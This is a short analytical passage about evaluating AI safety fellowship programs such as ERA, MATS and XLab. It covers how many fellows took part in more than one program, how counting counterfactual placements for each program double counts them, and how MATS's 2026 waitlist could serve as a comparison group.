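Enough people do more than one fellowship to distort the totals. In a hand count of 647 people from nine AI safety fellowships, 21.5% had done at least one other fellowship. About 20% of ERA's alumni did another one afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS's, which suggests that ERA also feeds people into later programs.

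Measuring counterfactual effects doesn't remove the double counting. If a fellow gets into MATS only because of a paper written at XLab, and then gets a job only because of MATS, there would be no job without both programs. Each program therefore has a counterfactual effect of one placement, but together they produced only one. A funder deciding whether to keep XLab open could fairly count the whole placement, as long as MATS was going to continue anyway, but a funder adding up the results of both programs would be counting it twice.

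MATS is well placed to measure its effect because it put 63 applicants on a waitlist in summer 2026. It could compare the careers of those who never got a place with those of the fellows who narrowly did. XLab could do the same with applicants it narrowly rejected, but with 15 to 20 fellows a summer, it would need several years of records to draw much of a conclusion.
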